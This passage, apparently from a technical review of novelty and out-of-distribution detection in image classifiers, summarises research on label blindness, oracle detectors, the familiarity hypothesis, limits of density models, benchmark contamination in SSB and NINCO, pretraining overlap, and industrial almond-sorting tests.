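where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Training only on images of the known classes does not help. Selecting images by class depends only on $x_2$, so it leaves the distribution of the independent part $x_1$ unchanged. Known and novel inputs therefore have the same distribution of embeddings, so every detector performs at chance. Yang and colleagues call this "label blindness".

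Their example is a network trained without labels on photographs of faces, which then had to detect unfamiliar facial expressions. A map of how much each image region influenced the embedding showed little influence from the eyebrows and mouth. Training with labels can cause the same problem if the labels leave out the relevant distinction, as they did for cats and dogs in the opening example.

Real images do not divide neatly into independent parts, and real networks compress imperfectly. To cover these less extreme cases, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for predicting a label from limited information. If the embedding contains very little information about the label, the error rate must still be high.

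They also cite a theorem by Federici and colleagues (2020) that applies to broad pretraining. If an embedding discards any information about its input, some labelling of inputs can be predicted from the full input but not from the embedding. That labelling may not matter to anyone. A broadly trained encoder might keep every distinction its users need, but broad training cannot guarantee this.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide label blindness. If the known and novel images come from different collections, a detector can succeed by using differences in background or style. Yang and colleagues therefore propose "adjacent" detection, which randomly splits the classes in one dataset into known and novel. They report that existing detectors trained without labels fail under the conditions their theory describes, and that zero-shot detectors fail similarly.

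### Estimating what an embedding contains

An oracle detector is a classifier trained on embeddings of both known and novel inputs and tested on other images from the same classes. Its performance gives a practical estimate of how well the embedding separates the two groups. A deployed system cannot use an oracle, because its designers do not have examples of the novel inputs it will receive. But if the oracle succeeds where an ordinary detector fails, the embedding contains useful information that the ordinary detector's score does not capture.

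Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, applied this method to ResNet-34 networks. Six classes were known and four were novel in CIFAR-10, while 80 were known and 20 were novel in CIFAR-100. The oracle was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Garrepalli also trained a second network on all the classes, including the novel ones, to estimate what a better embedding could achieve. The table gives AUROC.

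| Detector and embedding | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, ordinary embedding | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, ordinary embedding | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, embedding trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, a better score could have added about 0.13 and a better embedding another 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the oracle reached only 0.809 even when the network had trained on the novel classes. The remaining error must have other causes, such as the small images, the network's architecture or the random forest.

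Another of Garrepalli's experiments shows that adding information to an embedding may do little for an ordinary detector. Garrepalli trained a network to reconstruct each image as well as classify it, which forces the embedding to retain more detail. The oracle's AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.983 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.789 to 0.825 on CIFAR-100. The maximum logit's AUROC rose by only about 0.01 on each. The embedding had gained information useful for detecting the novel classes, but the maximum logit barely reflected it.

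Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. They tested the models on three novel sets: photographs of textures, pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories from the larger ImageNet that do not overlap in meaning with the known classes. Their oracle was a linear classifier, which separates embeddings with a flat boundary. Even when trained on both known and novel images, it could not clearly separate them on the harder sets.

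They attribute the oracle's remaining error, $1 - \text{AUROC}$, to "indistinguishable features" and call it irreducible. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate embeddings that a linear one cannot. The figure is still a useful estimate of a simple detector's error when it is given exact information about what to detect.

### Knowing which features matter

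Li and colleagues then asked how much of the Mahalanobis distance's error comes from features that do not help separate known from novel inputs. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which embeddings vary most, on the known and novel embeddings together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC, and computed the distance using only those. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

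A simple calculation shows why removing directions can help so much. Suppose known embeddings vary independently in each of $d$ directions, with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a known input then averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Now suppose novel inputs differ only by a shift of 4 units in one direction, which adds 16 to their average squared distance. A detector that uses that direction alone has an AUROC above 0.99. If it uses all the directions of a 768-dimensional embedding, a common size, the standard deviation for known inputs is about 39. The extra 16 is small compared with that, so AUROC falls to about 0.61. The embedding still contains the direction that separates the two groups almost perfectly, but variation in the other 767 hides it. A detector could miss the line on the viceroy's wing in the same way if the line affected only one direction.

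Which directions are useful depends on the kind of novelty. For one of the transformers, Li and colleagues chose the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD. Detection improved on that set but became much worse on textures and on iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines embeddings with logits, are meant to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions using only known data. On the transformers, they performed about the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

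Training a network on examples of novelty helps only if they resemble the novel inputs it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class called "unseen", made up of pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The third class helped the network detect bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

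Scores based on logits have a further problem because they measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so uncertainty about them is appropriate. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of around 0.6 when they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD. A classifier can also be confident about a novel object. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

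More elaborate measures of uncertainty do not remove this problem. A Bayesian classifier keeps a range of plausible parameter settings and becomes less certain when their predictions differ. Training on more known data narrows that range, so the predictions differ less, whether or not novel inputs exist. In Li and colleagues' test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made detection worse, until the classifier detected novel inputs about as well as an ordinary one.

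Broader pretraining and larger models reduce these errors, but a substantial part remains. The largest model in Li and colleagues' scaling comparison was ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 transformer pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. With ImageNet-OOD as the novel set, its linear oracle still had an error of over 5%. The best of six ordinary scores performed far worse than that oracle. Much of the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues used the novel images to select directions, so irrelevant features were again a major cause. At the usual threshold, the best logit-based score on this model still accepted 45% of the novel images.

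### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, an idea that COSTARR draws on. The paper applies this idea to the maximum logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, such as fur or wheels, that the network learned to recognise the known classes. A novel object usually activates fewer of these features, so its largest logit is lower, even though no feature represents what is new about the object.

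Their first evidence comes from counting active features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. With the activation threshold set at 1, images of known classes activated about ten features on average and images of novel classes about six.

This count does not show whether the missing features describe the object or its background, so Dietterich and Guyer also used photographs with each object's outline marked. Eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, were known, and seven, including cats, cars and sofas, were novel. They blurred the object in each known photograph, left the background sharp and recorded which features changed. A "presence feature" was one whose activation fell when they blurred the object.

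They then divided the drop in each novel image's logit among the types of feature. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with a positive weight accounted for 6.2 units of the drop. Features that normally activate when something is absent, and that count against the class, accounted for 1.1 units. All other features that responded to the object contributed less than 0.2 units combined. Across all 857 novel images, the positively weighted presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

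Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. One was that if familiar features drive detection, hiding a known object should make it look novel. When they blurred the object in known images, the AUROC for distinguishing those images from novel ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. This is a problem for the stopping proposal, because a system with such a detector might stop whenever something blocks its view of an ordinary object.

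Training on additional classes should also help, because it gives the network more specific features. One CIFAR-100 experiment used ten classes as known, ten as novel and the remaining eighty as extra training classes. Adding the eighty classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, so the gain did not seem to come from features that respond to novel objects. However, the experiment also increased the training data ninefold, and any theory in which better features improve detection would predict the same result.

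The remaining prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance. The maximum logit uses only the features relevant to each class, while the Mahalanobis distance applies one set of weights to all classes. On the hard half of Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, the maximum logit scored 0.732 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.515. The prediction also held on the four other tests.

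Results from broadly pretrained transformers fit this prediction less well. In Fort and colleagues' comparison, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on all five pretrained networks. MSP differs from the maximum logit, but it also relies on the features of the known classes. The familiarity hypothesis may therefore describe narrowly trained networks best. If pretraining has given a network features for unfamiliar objects, a distance in the embedding can reflect those features. Dietterich and Guyer did not rule this out, but they expected the maximum logit to keep working well even in that case.

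They compare narrow networks to the kittens in a well-known experiment by Blakemore and Cooper. Each kitten grew up surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines, and afterwards was almost blind to lines in the other direction. A kitten raised with vertical lines would chase a vertical rod but ignore it when the experimenters held it horizontally. This is only an analogy, but it illustrates how something new can have no effect on a visual system that has not learned to represent it.

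The hypothesis predicts two more ways for detection to fail, neither of which Dietterich and Guyer tested. Someone could hide a novel object by altering the image slightly to activate familiar features. A novel object could also go unnoticed beside a familiar one, because the familiar object would keep the maximum logit high. For such scenes, Dietterich and Guyer suggest scoring each object separately, but that requires a system that can pick out objects it has never learned.

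The hypothesis also implies that detection should get harder as novel classes become more similar to known ones. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to test this by arranging classes in a hierarchy and creating sets of novel classes at increasing distances from the known ones. The paper uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes so similar to known ones that a classifier confidently confuses the two. For example, a viceroy butterfly has nearly all the features of a monarch, so a detector that looks for missing features finds almost none.

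### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A density model seems to avoid these problems because it does not need class labels or a classifier's features. It learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the known data and rejects inputs where the density is low. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the ideal detector as one that accepts an input when its true density exceeds a threshold.

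Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this rule can fail even if the model knows the density exactly. Density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function $g$ turns $x$ into a new coordinate $y = g(x)$, the new density in one dimension is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

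Suppose known data $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so 0.1 looks more unusual. If we record $x^2$ instead, the new density is $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere, and no value looks unusual. If we record $x^4$, the density becomes $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$. This is 50 at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.6 at $x = 0.9$, so now 0.9 looks more unusual. All three versions contain the same information, since anyone can convert one into another. The total variation distance between known and novel data is also the same in all three.

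Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Take any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. In one dimension, the coordinate

$$g(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)} \, dt$$

has slope $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so the new density is $p_X(x)$ divided by that slope, which is $s(x)$. In more dimensions, it is enough to change one coordinate in this way. Some invertible change of coordinates therefore produces any ranking of inputs that one likes, including one that places every anomaly above every normal input.

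Requiring the embeddings to follow a standard distribution does not make density a reliable measure of novelty. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the usual coordinates are arbitrary, because cameras and image formats are not designed for detecting anomalies. Their example is an image of random pixels. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a perfect density model would flag only the grey ones. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones because they all have nearly the same colour, while the black ones are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger.

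Li and colleagues give an example in which the coordinates stay fixed and detection is limited by missing information about novelty. Known values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel values follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring values by the exact density of the known data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because −2 and 2 get the same score even though a value near −2 is almost certainly known. A model that wrongly places the mean of the known data far to the left ranks smaller values as more normal and reaches 0.921, the best possible AUROC. If the novel values had a mean of −2 instead, the same model would reach only 0.079.

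Real embeddings can show the same conflict. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the embeddings of a ResNet-50, using one normal distribution per class and the covariance from the Mahalanobis distance. As they gradually replaced this covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the density model fit the known images steadily worse but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images.

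Some researchers instead measure typicality, meaning whether an input resembles a usual sample from the distribution, much as ReSCOPED does. But typicality also depends on the choice of features. Li and colleagues point out that the centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution looks atypical when measured by distance from the centre, but typical when measured by the average of the coordinates.

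What a detector needs is the probability that an input is novel. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel and novel inputs have density $q(x)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, q(x)}{\pi \, q(x) + (1-\pi) \, p(x)}.$$

This depends on the ratio of $q$ to $p$, which does not change with the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh therefore regard methods based on this ratio as more promising, but these methods require an explicit guess about $q$, the distribution of anomalies. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about the novel data.

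The two papers disagree about why density models fail in practice. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame inaccurate models. Le Lan and Dinh say that conclusion depends on assuming that known and novel data never overlap. They doubt this assumption because even slight random noise would make the two overlap. Both agree that the known data alone cannot determine what to reject.

Sometimes even images of the novel class are not enough to distinguish it from a known one. Galil and colleagues mention the white cue ball and the ping-pong ball, which look very similar and differ mainly in what people use them for. Some tasks can treat such pairs, or pairs such as the viceroy and monarch butterflies, as the same class, so their benchmark code lets users decide whether to count them as different. The designer of a stopping system must also decide which differences are worth stopping for.

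## Were the "unknown" classes really unknown?

Every AUROC and FPR95 given so far depends on someone's judgment about which test images are novel. That judgment is sometimes wrong, because the images contain known objects or because the supposedly novel class was in the data used to define what the detector treats as known. Both mistakes make detectors look worse than they are. In other tests the class is outside the task, but the network learned about it in pretraining. This more often makes a detector look better than it would on something entirely new, but can also make the detector look worse.

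### Known objects in the novel images

Bitterwolf and colleagues took 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its thousand classes. Leaving out unclear cases, they found such objects in 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard, 53.4% in its easy counterpart and 38.2% in the set that Galil and colleagues built. Two other sets were much cleaner, at 2.5% and 4.9%. (With 400 images, each of the higher figures could be off by about five points.)

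Some of this contamination comes from the choice of categories. SSB counts the rainbow lorikeet as novel, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. Other images belong to a suitable category but also show an object from a known class, such as the plate in a photo of a table knife.

Suppose a share $c$ of the "novel" images contain known objects. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $e$ of the truly novel ones, the test reports

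$$\text{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,e.$$

A perfect detector would have $e = 0$. If it accepted the contaminated images as often as ordinary known ones, its FPR95 on SSB-hard would still be 0.416 × 0.95, or about 40%.

The contamination also penalises better classifiers more, because they are more likely to recognise the known object. Suppose a strong classifier accepts 90% of the contaminated images and 30% of the truly novel ones, while a weak classifier accepts 50% of each. On SSB-hard, the strong classifier would have a measured false-acceptance rate of 55% and the weak one 50%, so the weak one would look better even though it accepts more of the truly novel images.

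Bitterwolf and colleagues give real examples of this. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is a known class, and accepted the image. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence and rejected it. The test counted the transformer's answer as a mistake and the ResNet's as a success.

Their before-and-after figures on Galil and colleagues' set also show that more accurate classifiers tended to benefit more from cleaning. With MSP as the score, removing contaminated and unclear images lowered FPR95 by 9.7 points for a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k (86.3% accuracy), 4.0 points for the version without that pretraining (84.4%), and 1.4 points for a ResNet-50 (80.4%). Exceptions include the small EfficientNet-B0, which improved by 4.8 points despite an accuracy of only 77.7%. Contamination can also hide part of a better score's advantage.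 On a test set of plant, animal and fungus species, cleaning improved results by 33 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 26 for MSP, both on the same transformer.

#### What this does to the reported correlations

Contamination probably weakened the reported link between accuracy and detection. AUROC is also an average over the contaminated and clean images:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A_{\text{novel}} + c\,A_{\text{contaminated}}.$$

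As classifiers improve, $A_{\text{novel}}$ should rise, but $A_{\text{contaminated}}$ should fall towards 0.5, because the classifier increasingly treats hidden known objects like any other known objects. These changes partly cancel, so the correlations of 0.88 and 0.63 that Vaze and colleagues found across architectures, and the 0.65 that Galil and colleagues found, may be too low. This is not certain, since contamination is worst on the easy half of SSB, yet the correlation among ResNets there was still 1.00.

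Contamination could have a large effect on absolute scores. The ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 72.8% on SSB-hard might have reached as much as 89% on the truly novel images, if the contaminated images scored like ordinary known ones. This is an upper estimate, because many of the known objects in the contaminated images are small or in the background.

Galil and colleagues' hardest level may contain the most known objects. They ranked categories by how confidently each classifier labelled their images, which would tend to place categories full of known objects among the hardest. A stronger classifier would recognise more of those objects, so its hardest level could be the most contaminated. This might explain part of the drop in correlation at the hardest levels.

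However, cleaning does not make near-OOD detection easy. MSP still wrongly accepted 51% of the clean SSB-hard images with the pretrained ConvNeXt-B and 73% with the version trained only on ImageNet-1K.

#### How NINCO avoids the problem

Researchers cannot use ImageNet's category tree to filter out known objects automatically. The "alley cat" category, for example, is neither above nor below the known cat classes in the tree, but its pictures show cats that belong to those classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO by hand. More than half of its 64 classes are species from an existing collection of wildlife photographs, and the rest include foods, household objects and places.

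They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and rejected it if it fitted any of the names listed for a known class. The Sumatran orangutan fails this test because it fits the name "orangutan", which one ImageNet class lists alongside *Pongo pygmaeus*, the Latin name for the Bornean species only.

They then inspected every image. Since nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, the screen also showed a vision transformer's five best guesses. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the novel object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Showing these guesses may have given similar networks a slight advantage, because the inspectors were more likely to notice known objects that the transformer recognised.

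On this cleaner test, MSP's FPR95 falls roughly linearly as accuracy rises. Contamination therefore does not explain the correlation between accuracy and detection, at least for MSP.

NINCO's strict definition has a drawback for the stopping proposal. One of the contaminated images that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe shows a flying fox, a large bat outside the known classes, with oranges in the background. The transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image. That is correct if the test is whether the image contains a known object, but a system meant to stop for unfamiliar animals would have missed the bat. NINCO excludes such images, so it does not test the case that worried Dietterich and Guyer, in which a familiar object hides an unfamiliar one. Its classes were also chosen to be difficult, not sampled at random from what a system might meet, so its error rates do not predict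 how often a system would fail in use.

### Novel classes in the pretraining data

Even a clean test image can show a category the network saw in pretraining. Vaze and colleagues drew both halves of SSB from a processed version of ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on the full collection may have learned the novel categories with their labels. They concede this for their vision transformer, and their MLP-Mixer had the same pretraining. These two networks might detect the novel classes better than their accuracy would suggest, which makes the correlation across architectures harder to interpret. The correlation among ResNets trained only on ImageNet-1K is not affected.

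The same doubt applies to the gains that pretraining brings on CIFAR. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, cited by Bitterwolf and colleagues, suggested that ImageNet-21k pretraining helps on the CIFAR pair partly because many CIFAR-100 classes also appear in that dataset.

To test this on NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues ran an ImageNet-21k classifier on each novel class and checked whether any of its eight most common predictions described that class. They found a match for 55 of the 64 classes. If pretraining helps mainly by teaching the network the novel classes, it should help much more on those 55 than on the other nine. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the relative Mahalanobis distance, with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining.

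| Architecture | 9 classes without overlap: no pretraining | 9 classes without overlap: pretraining | 55 classes with overlap: no pretraining | 55 classes with overlap: pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 56.2 | 36.9 | 57.2 | 30.2 |
| BiT | 56.8 | 42.1 | 65.3 | 45.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 56.9 | 42.7 | 60.6 | 55.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.8 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 43.2 |
| DeiT3-B | 57.4 | 43.6 | 59.7 | 49.6 |
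| EfficientNetV2-M | 51.4 | 46.9 | 55.5 | 52.4 |

On average, pretraining lowered the error by 14.3 points on the classes without overlap and by 13.8 points on those with it. ViT-B and BiT gained more on the classes with overlap, and the other four models gained more on those without. These results show no sign that the benefit depends on the model having seen the novel class during pretraining.

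The comparison is weak, though, because nine classes are very few and they differ from the other 55 in difficulty. The nine include cupcakes, waffles, fireworks and high heels, which could easily appear in ImageNet-21k photographs even without a category of their own. Many of the matches are also broad, such as "octopus" for the ruby octopus and "microorganism" for two kinds of cyanobacteria. A better test would compare classes that were certainly in the network's training data with classes that certainly weren't.

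A detector may accept a novel class as known even if its model learned that class in pretraining. The Galápagos fur seal is a novel class in NINCO, and the closest known class is the sea lion. A transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the fur seal images "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion". But a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the thousand known classes accepted 98% of them as known when Mahalanobis distance was the score. Either fine-tuning removed the distinction between the two animals or the score did not reflect it.

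### Can familiarity make detection harder?

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested novel images that resemble the pretraining data. They froze encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a final linear layer on the known classes. The novel images came from 30 ImageNet classes, minus any that overlapped with the known ones. The encoders had been pretrained on these same classes, but with different images.

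The encoders differed in whether pretraining had used labels. MoCo v2, like DINO, does without them. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the results in percent were:

| Encoder | Accuracy | AUROC on CIFAR-10, MSP | AUROC on ImageNet classes, MSP | AUROC on ImageNet classes, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.8 | 73.9 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
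| ViT-S, labels | 75.7 | 75.7 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 100.0 |

The DINO encoder was slightly more accurate than the one pretrained with labels and almost as good at rejecting CIFAR-10, but its AUROC was 33 points lower on the ImageNet classes, which both encoders had seen in pretraining. Here too, accuracy did not predict detection.

Miyai and colleagues explain the difference by how each method arranges its embeddings. Pretraining with labels pulls all images of a class together, so a "novel" class seen in pretraining forms a compact group that likely lies outside the known classes' regions. Pretraining without labels leaves images of the class more scattered, and some land inside a known region. This explanation is plausible, but they illustrate the arrangement with a drawing rather than measuring it.

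CLIP had a similar weakness when they used it with a trained linear layer instead of class names. On CIFAR-100, CLIP was more accurate than a transformer pretrained with labels (82.4% versus 80.3%), but its AUROC on the ImageNet classes was 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for the transformer. They assumed that CLIP had seen similar images in pretraining.

The score in the last column of the table ignores the linear layer. It measures the distance from an input's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the known training embeddings, after scaling all embeddings to the same length. On these images it was almost perfect, even for MoCo v2, where MSP had performed at chance. The encoder therefore had the information needed to separate the two sets, and the linear layer discarded it.

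That information may have little to do with the classes. CIFAR images are tiny and were enlarged to 224 pixels across, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp, so an embedding that encodes blur could separate them without distinguishing any objects. The Caltech-101 experiment avoids this problem because that dataset consists of ordinary photographs. In that experiment, the nearest-neighbour score raised AUROC for MoCo v2 from 85.4% to 96.4%, a substantial but smaller gain. Blur cannot explain the differences between encoders in the MSP results, because every encoder received the same images.

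Overlap with pretraining can therefore bias a test in either direction. If pretraining used labels, the overlap may well make the "unknown" classes easier to detect than new ones would be. If it used no labels and the score depends on a linear layer, classes seen in pretraining can be unusually hard to reject as unknown.

### A trained class in the data that defines "known"

A detector such as the Mahalanobis distance must be fitted to examples of known data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows the effect of including the supposedly novel class in those examples. The network sorted scanned documents by type, and memos served as the novel class because they resemble other office documents. But the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's fitting data still included them.

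The detector under study, which measures how a document's embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off, had an AUROC of 0.326. This is well below 0.5, so the detector usually ranked memos as more normal than documents of the known types. Treating memos as known was correct given the data used to fit the detector.

Balachandran then deleted memos from both the training data and the fitting data and retrained the network, which raised the AUROC to 0.911. The plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and a nearest-neighbour score from 0.634 to 0.924. Keeping the original network but replacing memos with advertisements, which the network had never trained on, also raised the AUROC, to 0.936.

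An oracle detector helps distinguish this mistake from a class that is simply hard to detect. The oracle separated memos perfectly in the faulty test because the network had learned memos as a class of their own. In a test without this mistake, a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware was hard to detect. Ordinary detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on it, but the oracle reached only 0.882. Balachandran therefore treats a test as suspect if the oracle scores at least 0.95 while the better of two ordinary detectors stays below 0.65.

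To check this rule, Balachandran introduced the mistake in 20 tests on CIFAR images and compared them with 32 sound tests. The rule flagged 18 of the 20 flawed tests and one of the sound ones. A more direct comparison kept the network and the novel class the same and removed the class only from the detector's fitting data. The best ordinary AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 when the fitting data included the class, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when it didn't.

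Those higher scores may still be inflated, because the networks had trained on the "novel" classes with labels. Removing a class from the detector's fitting data stops the detector from treating it as known, but testing how the network handles a class it never learned to separate requires retraining the network without that class.

This mistake does not seem to have distorted the standard image tests. Balachandran applied the rule to 24 common pairings of known and novel datasets, and it flagged only one, a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as novel. That pairing did not contain the mistake. It was flagged because it is hard enough that ordinary detectors scored 0.635, slightly below the limit, while the oracle scored 0.953. Low AUROCs on CIFAR therefore reflect real difficulty. The risk is greater when researchers create a near-OOD test by relabelling one of a model's own training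 classes.

### Novel to the task or novel to the encoder?

The complaint about pretraining has a good answer if we define novelty relative to the task, as Ming and colleagues do. A designer is then entitled to use what the encoder learned in pretraining, much as a customs officer may use general knowledge to notice that a parcel contains something not on the form.

The reply works for a fixed task where the unfamiliar inputs are mostly ordinary things outside a short list. For example, a wildlife camera might have to identify ten species and set aside pictures of anything else. Nearly all the other animals it photographs will be species that people have photographed many times. A test using such species is realistic even if they appear in the pretraining data, because the species the camera encounters in use will generally appear there too.

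It does not work when the input is also new to the encoder, as a species discovered after pretraining or a newly invented machine might be. A test on familiar classes does not measure performance on these. Let $r$ be the share of novel inputs that the encoder already knows, $e_f$ the detector's error on those and $e_u$ its error on the rest. Its overall error on novel inputs is

$$e = r\,e_f + (1-r)\,e_u.$$

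Most tests of broadly pretrained encoders come close to measuring only $e_f$, the error on novel inputs that are familiar from pretraining. Suppose $e_f$ is 30% and $e_u$ is 70%. If 95% of the novel inputs are familiar, the overall error is 32%, which is a good estimate of $e_f$. If only half are familiar, the overall error is 50%. To judge how good the estimate is, the test's designer would need to know both $r$ and $e_u$, and neither is easy to estimate when nobody can search the pretraining data for every possible object.

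The definition also leaves open why pretraining helps. An encoder might reject fur seals because it learned that category or because it learned to represent details of animals in general, and only the second ability would help with an undiscovered species. Results on the nine NINCO classes without overlap favour the more general explanation, but they aren't conclusive because the classes are few and may well have appeared in pretraining photographs.

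A stricter test can use dates to choose novel classes that the network could not have seen in pretraining, as Fort and colleagues did in their experiment on bacteria. An image test could use species first described, or products first sold, after the collection of an encoder's pretraining data ended.

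## Where do broad representations still miss novelty?

A broadly trained encoder can fail to distinguish even common, long-known objects. For example, few people post close-up photographs of wheat grains with captions that name the variety, so an encoder trained on web images may never have learned the differences between varieties. An encoder can also represent the relevant distinction among so many others that a detector cannot pick it out. An oracle detector helps tell these two problems apart, because it can find a distinction hidden among others but not one that the embedding lacks.

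### Almonds on a sorting line

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran small objects through a prototype industrial sorting machine to test detectors on images that hardly appear on the web. The machine photographs each item in free fall against a blue background. The collection has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, of which 387 are foods and the rest are things like glass, stones and cigarette butts. Contamination is very low, with something unexpected in 25 of about 64,000 images checked.

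One of the four tasks comes from a real food-sorting application. The known classes are seven kinds of almond product, with about 9,400 training images. The near-OOD set has 500 images from each of 380 other food classes. Many of these foods look nothing like almonds, so the set is easier than the term "near-OOD" suggests.

CLIP did badly even at telling the known classes apart. Its accuracy was 20% with standard prompts and 35% after Krumpl and colleagues tuned the wording, compared with about 14% for guessing. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the almond images reached 95.5%. The table gives near-OOD results for CLIP and for ConvNeXt-P, a small convolutional network that Krumpl and colleagues trained on the almond images with and without pretraining on ImageNet-1K.

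| Network and score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names only, MCM | 43.7 | 96.1 |
| CLIP tuned on a few almond images, GalLop | 73.7 | 89.9 |
| ConvNeXt-P from scratch, MSP | 73.1 | 83.5 |
| ConvNeXt-P from scratch, ViM | 62.2 | 84.1 |
| ConvNeXt-P from scratch, GRAM | 91.4 | 35.0 |
| ConvNeXt-P pretrained, MSP | 87.7 | 59.5 |
| ConvNeXt-P pretrained, ViM | 93.2 | 30.7 |
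| ConvNeXt-P pretrained, GRAM | 93.6 | 36.7 |

With names alone, CLIP did worse than chance. For example, it usually rated a plain red square as more almond-like than an almond. Its AUROC fell as the images became less like almonds, from 37.5% on non-food objects to 22.9% on images from ordinary photo collections and 9.6% on artificial images such as noise and plain colours.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to gaps in CLIP's training data. CLIP works well when those data include something similar to the input, but industrial close-ups are rare on the web. They conclude that such models cannot be a universal solution to OOD detection. However, the comparison favours the specialised networks, which had thousands of almond images while CLIP had only seven names. Krumpl and colleagues also didn't apply a Mahalanobis distance or an oracle to CLIP's image embeddings, so the weakness could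 be in the image encoder or in how CLIP matches images to the names.

Broad pretraining can still help here, as the last three rows of the table show. Pretraining on ImageNet raised ViM's AUROC by 31 points, even though ImageNet photographs look nothing like the images from the sorting machine. It made little difference to GRAM, which also uses earlier layers of the network.

Specialised training didn't make detection reliable either. With a ResNet-18 trained on the almonds, GRAM accepted 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts, perhaps understandably, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. These rates apply when the machine can throw away 5% of good almonds, which Krumpl and colleagues consider too wasteful for industry. With a 1% limit, GRAM wrongly accepted an average of 55% of near-OOD images across the four tasks and two networks, up from 36%.

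### Unseen diagnoses

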